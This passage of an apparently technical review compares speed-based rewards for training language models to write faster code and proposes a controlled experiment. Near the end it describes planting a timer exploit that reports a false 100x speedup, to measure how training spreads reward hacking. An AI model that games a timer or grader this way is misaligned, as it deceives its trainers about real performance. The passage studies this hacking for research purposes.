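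A single extreme speedup could erase its lead in the arithmetic mean, and extreme values are more common among real speedups than a bell curve predicts. If one of the raw-ratio model's 242 correct kernels had a speedup of 160 instead of a typical speedup, the two models' arithmetic means would be about equal. That change would raise the raw-ratio model's geometric mean by only 2%.

### How much the logarithm's lead depends on the metric

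The percentages that Guo and colleagues report when comparing rewards are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests they used 97 test tasks. If so, the model trained on the logarithm beat PyTorch on 18 tasks, the one trained on $s^{0.25}$ on 14, and the one trained on the raw ratio on 3. The logarithm's lead over the raw ratio is too large to come from the choice of tasks, but its four-task lead over $s^{0.25}$ could easily be chance. They give no average speedup for each reward in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the logarithm also won on the geometric mean.

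In their main results, the ranking of the models depends on the metric. Counting only correct kernels, their 7-billion-parameter model had a geometric mean speedup of 1.20 without any search at test time, and GPT-5.2 had 1.34. This metric rewards a model for failing on tasks where its kernel would have been slow. When every failed task counted as a speedup of 1, as if the user kept the original program, both models scored 1.08. On single operations, the trained model's faster rate was 32% and GPT-5.2's was 17%.

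### A reward scored by its own terms

*RLPF* trains a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, on tasks that come with both a baseline and an expert's program. For a correct program with running time $T_{\text{new}}$, the main part of the reward is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{expert}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

A program earns a further 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. Failed programs earn between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far they get. Every correct program earns at least 0.15. The speed metrics on the test set are the same three quantities used in the speed reward.

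The model trained with the full reward beat the baseline on 46.4% of tasks, compared with 31.7% for the model trained on running time alone, and its average progress towards the expert was 38.6% instead of 24.7%. It was also correct more often, on 54.6% of tasks compared with 37.9%. Among correct programs, 85% beat the baseline under the full reward and 84% under the running-time reward. Most of the advantage therefore came from writing more correct programs, which the credit for partial progress may explain better than the speed terms do.

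The full reward's lead was smaller on EffiBench-X, a benchmark without expert times. On problems that both the trained and the original model solved, the geometric mean improvement in running time was 3.9% with the full reward and 1.1% with a reward for running time alone. The trained model was faster than the original on 57.9% of the problems with the full reward and on 50.9% with running time alone. *RLPF* doesn't establish that these differences are statistically significant.

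One ablation suggests that results may vary a lot between runs. Removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered correctness from 54.6% to 39.9%. Removing the 0.16 bonus, or the partial credit for failures, also left correctness at about 40%. A small bonus for expert-level speed seems unlikely to affect correctness that much, and an unusually good run with the full reward would produce the same pattern. *RLPF* used one seed per reward and cautions that its results cannot show that each part of the reward is necessary.

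### Sixty ways of scoring the same models

Only Chambon and colleagues systematically tested whether the best model stays the best when the metric changes. They scored each model in 60 ways, varying the percentile required, the time limit and the choice of speed tests. The model trained to reach the fastest 50% of human solutions came within one point of the best score in 58 of the 60.

Another reward, which set each test's time limit at the slowest time among the best 80% of human solutions, looked almost as good in the main results. The model trained on it came within two points of the best score in 52 of the 60 evaluations, but within one point in only 16. Weaker models often did better under rules similar to those used in their training, so matching the training reward to the evaluation metric does give an advantage.

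However, all 60 scores are pass rates. A program just inside the limit counts the same as one a hundred times faster, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would compare on mean or total speed.

The ranking of two rewards for Qwen 2.5 32B reversed when both the problems and the metric changed. Chambon and colleagues compared a single percentile threshold with a gated reward that had several speed levels. On their own problems, 39.6% of the single-threshold model's attempts were correct and in the fastest half of human solutions, compared with 36.3% for the model trained with several levels. In the median-program comparisons on LiveCodeBench, the model trained with several levels beat the correctness-trained model 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the single-threshold model. It also solved more problems on the first attempt, 52.4% compared with 49.1%. The paper gives no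 run-to-run variation for these win rates, so the reversal is only a reason not to rely on one benchmark.

Their results show that a bounded reward can help with search. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct and in the fastest 10% of human solutions was 9.6% after training on correctness with the added tests, and 18.6% after training with the 30% percentile threshold. A raw speedup reward might have done even better on this measure, but they did not train on one.

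### An experiment that would decide

A deciding experiment would train the same starting model on the same tasks separately with each of the five rewards, under both GRPO and mean-centred advantages. The estimator should vary because it can change a reward's effect. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a pass/fail reward with one equal to the share of tests passed. The graded reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but much less under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. By the end of training, the two rewards gave almost equal results. Under RLOO, first-attempt accuracy was 41.0% with the pass/fail reward and 40.8% with the graded reward.

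The rewards should be scaled to agree wherever possible, so that differences in scale don't decide the result. With failures at 0, the rewards $s$, $1+\log_2 s$ and $\min(s,3)$ all equal 1 for a program that matches the baseline and 2 for one that is twice as fast. Between those speedups they differ by less than 0.09, so the large differences come from programs slower than the baseline and from speedups above 2. The logarithmic reward also needs a floor, so that no correct program scores lower than a failure. Milestone and rank rewards could give correct programs values between 1 and 2.

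Researchers should time programs in a processor simulator, as Shypula and colleagues did, so that they know the true speedup of every program. They could then plant an exploit of known size. For example, calling a certain harmless function would make the timer report a ratio of 100 whatever the program's real speed. A little supervised training beforehand could make the model call the function in about 1% of its programs. The software would log every call without penalising it, so researchers could measure the exploit's spread without relying on a detector.

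Each reward would also need runs without the exploit. In those runs, differences between the rewards would come from what each one encourages and how well the model learns from it. Comparing them with the runs that include the exploit would show how well each reward protects training. A smaller set of runs could vary the exploit's ratio from 3 to 10,000. Some tasks should have a real shortcut worth a speedup of 50 or more, to test whether models trained with bounded rewards miss it. Others should offer a choice between a dependable rewrite and a riskier one with a higher average speedup.

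Five seeds per condition would be enough to detect fairly small differences. Chambon and colleagues estimate that a single run of their 7-billion-parameter model has a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points on the share of attempts in the fastest half. With five seeds for each reward, the margin on the difference between two rewards would be about 0.9 points. The choice of test problems adds further uncertainty, about 4.3 points for a single score of their CWM 32B model on 302 problems. Comparing the models problem by problem would remove some of this uncertainty.

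Testing two estimators and five rewards, with and without the exploit, on five seeds each would take 100 runs. One run took 597 GPU-hours in *RLPF* and about 1,500 for Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, so the experiment would need roughly 60,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours at those sizes, and less with a smaller model. Chambon and colleagues screened rewards using little compute by replaying human solutions and checking whether better ones earned more. How well a reward ordered the solutions correlated with later training results, with rank correlations of about 0.8 in absolute value. The same screening could remove poor settings before the full runs.

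The results should include correctness, the exploit's share of samples, and every metric in the table above, calculated from true speedups. Each average should appear twice, once for correct programs only and once with failures counted as a speedup of 1. Every run should be scored at the same training step. *RLPF* instead chooses the checkpoint where the smoothed training reward peaks, which could select the model that uses the exploit most.

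There would be a strong case for repairing the measurement if the raw ratio produced the highest true mean speedup without the exploit but not with it. If milestones did best on every metric even without the exploit, protection from extreme speedups could not be the main reason for their success.
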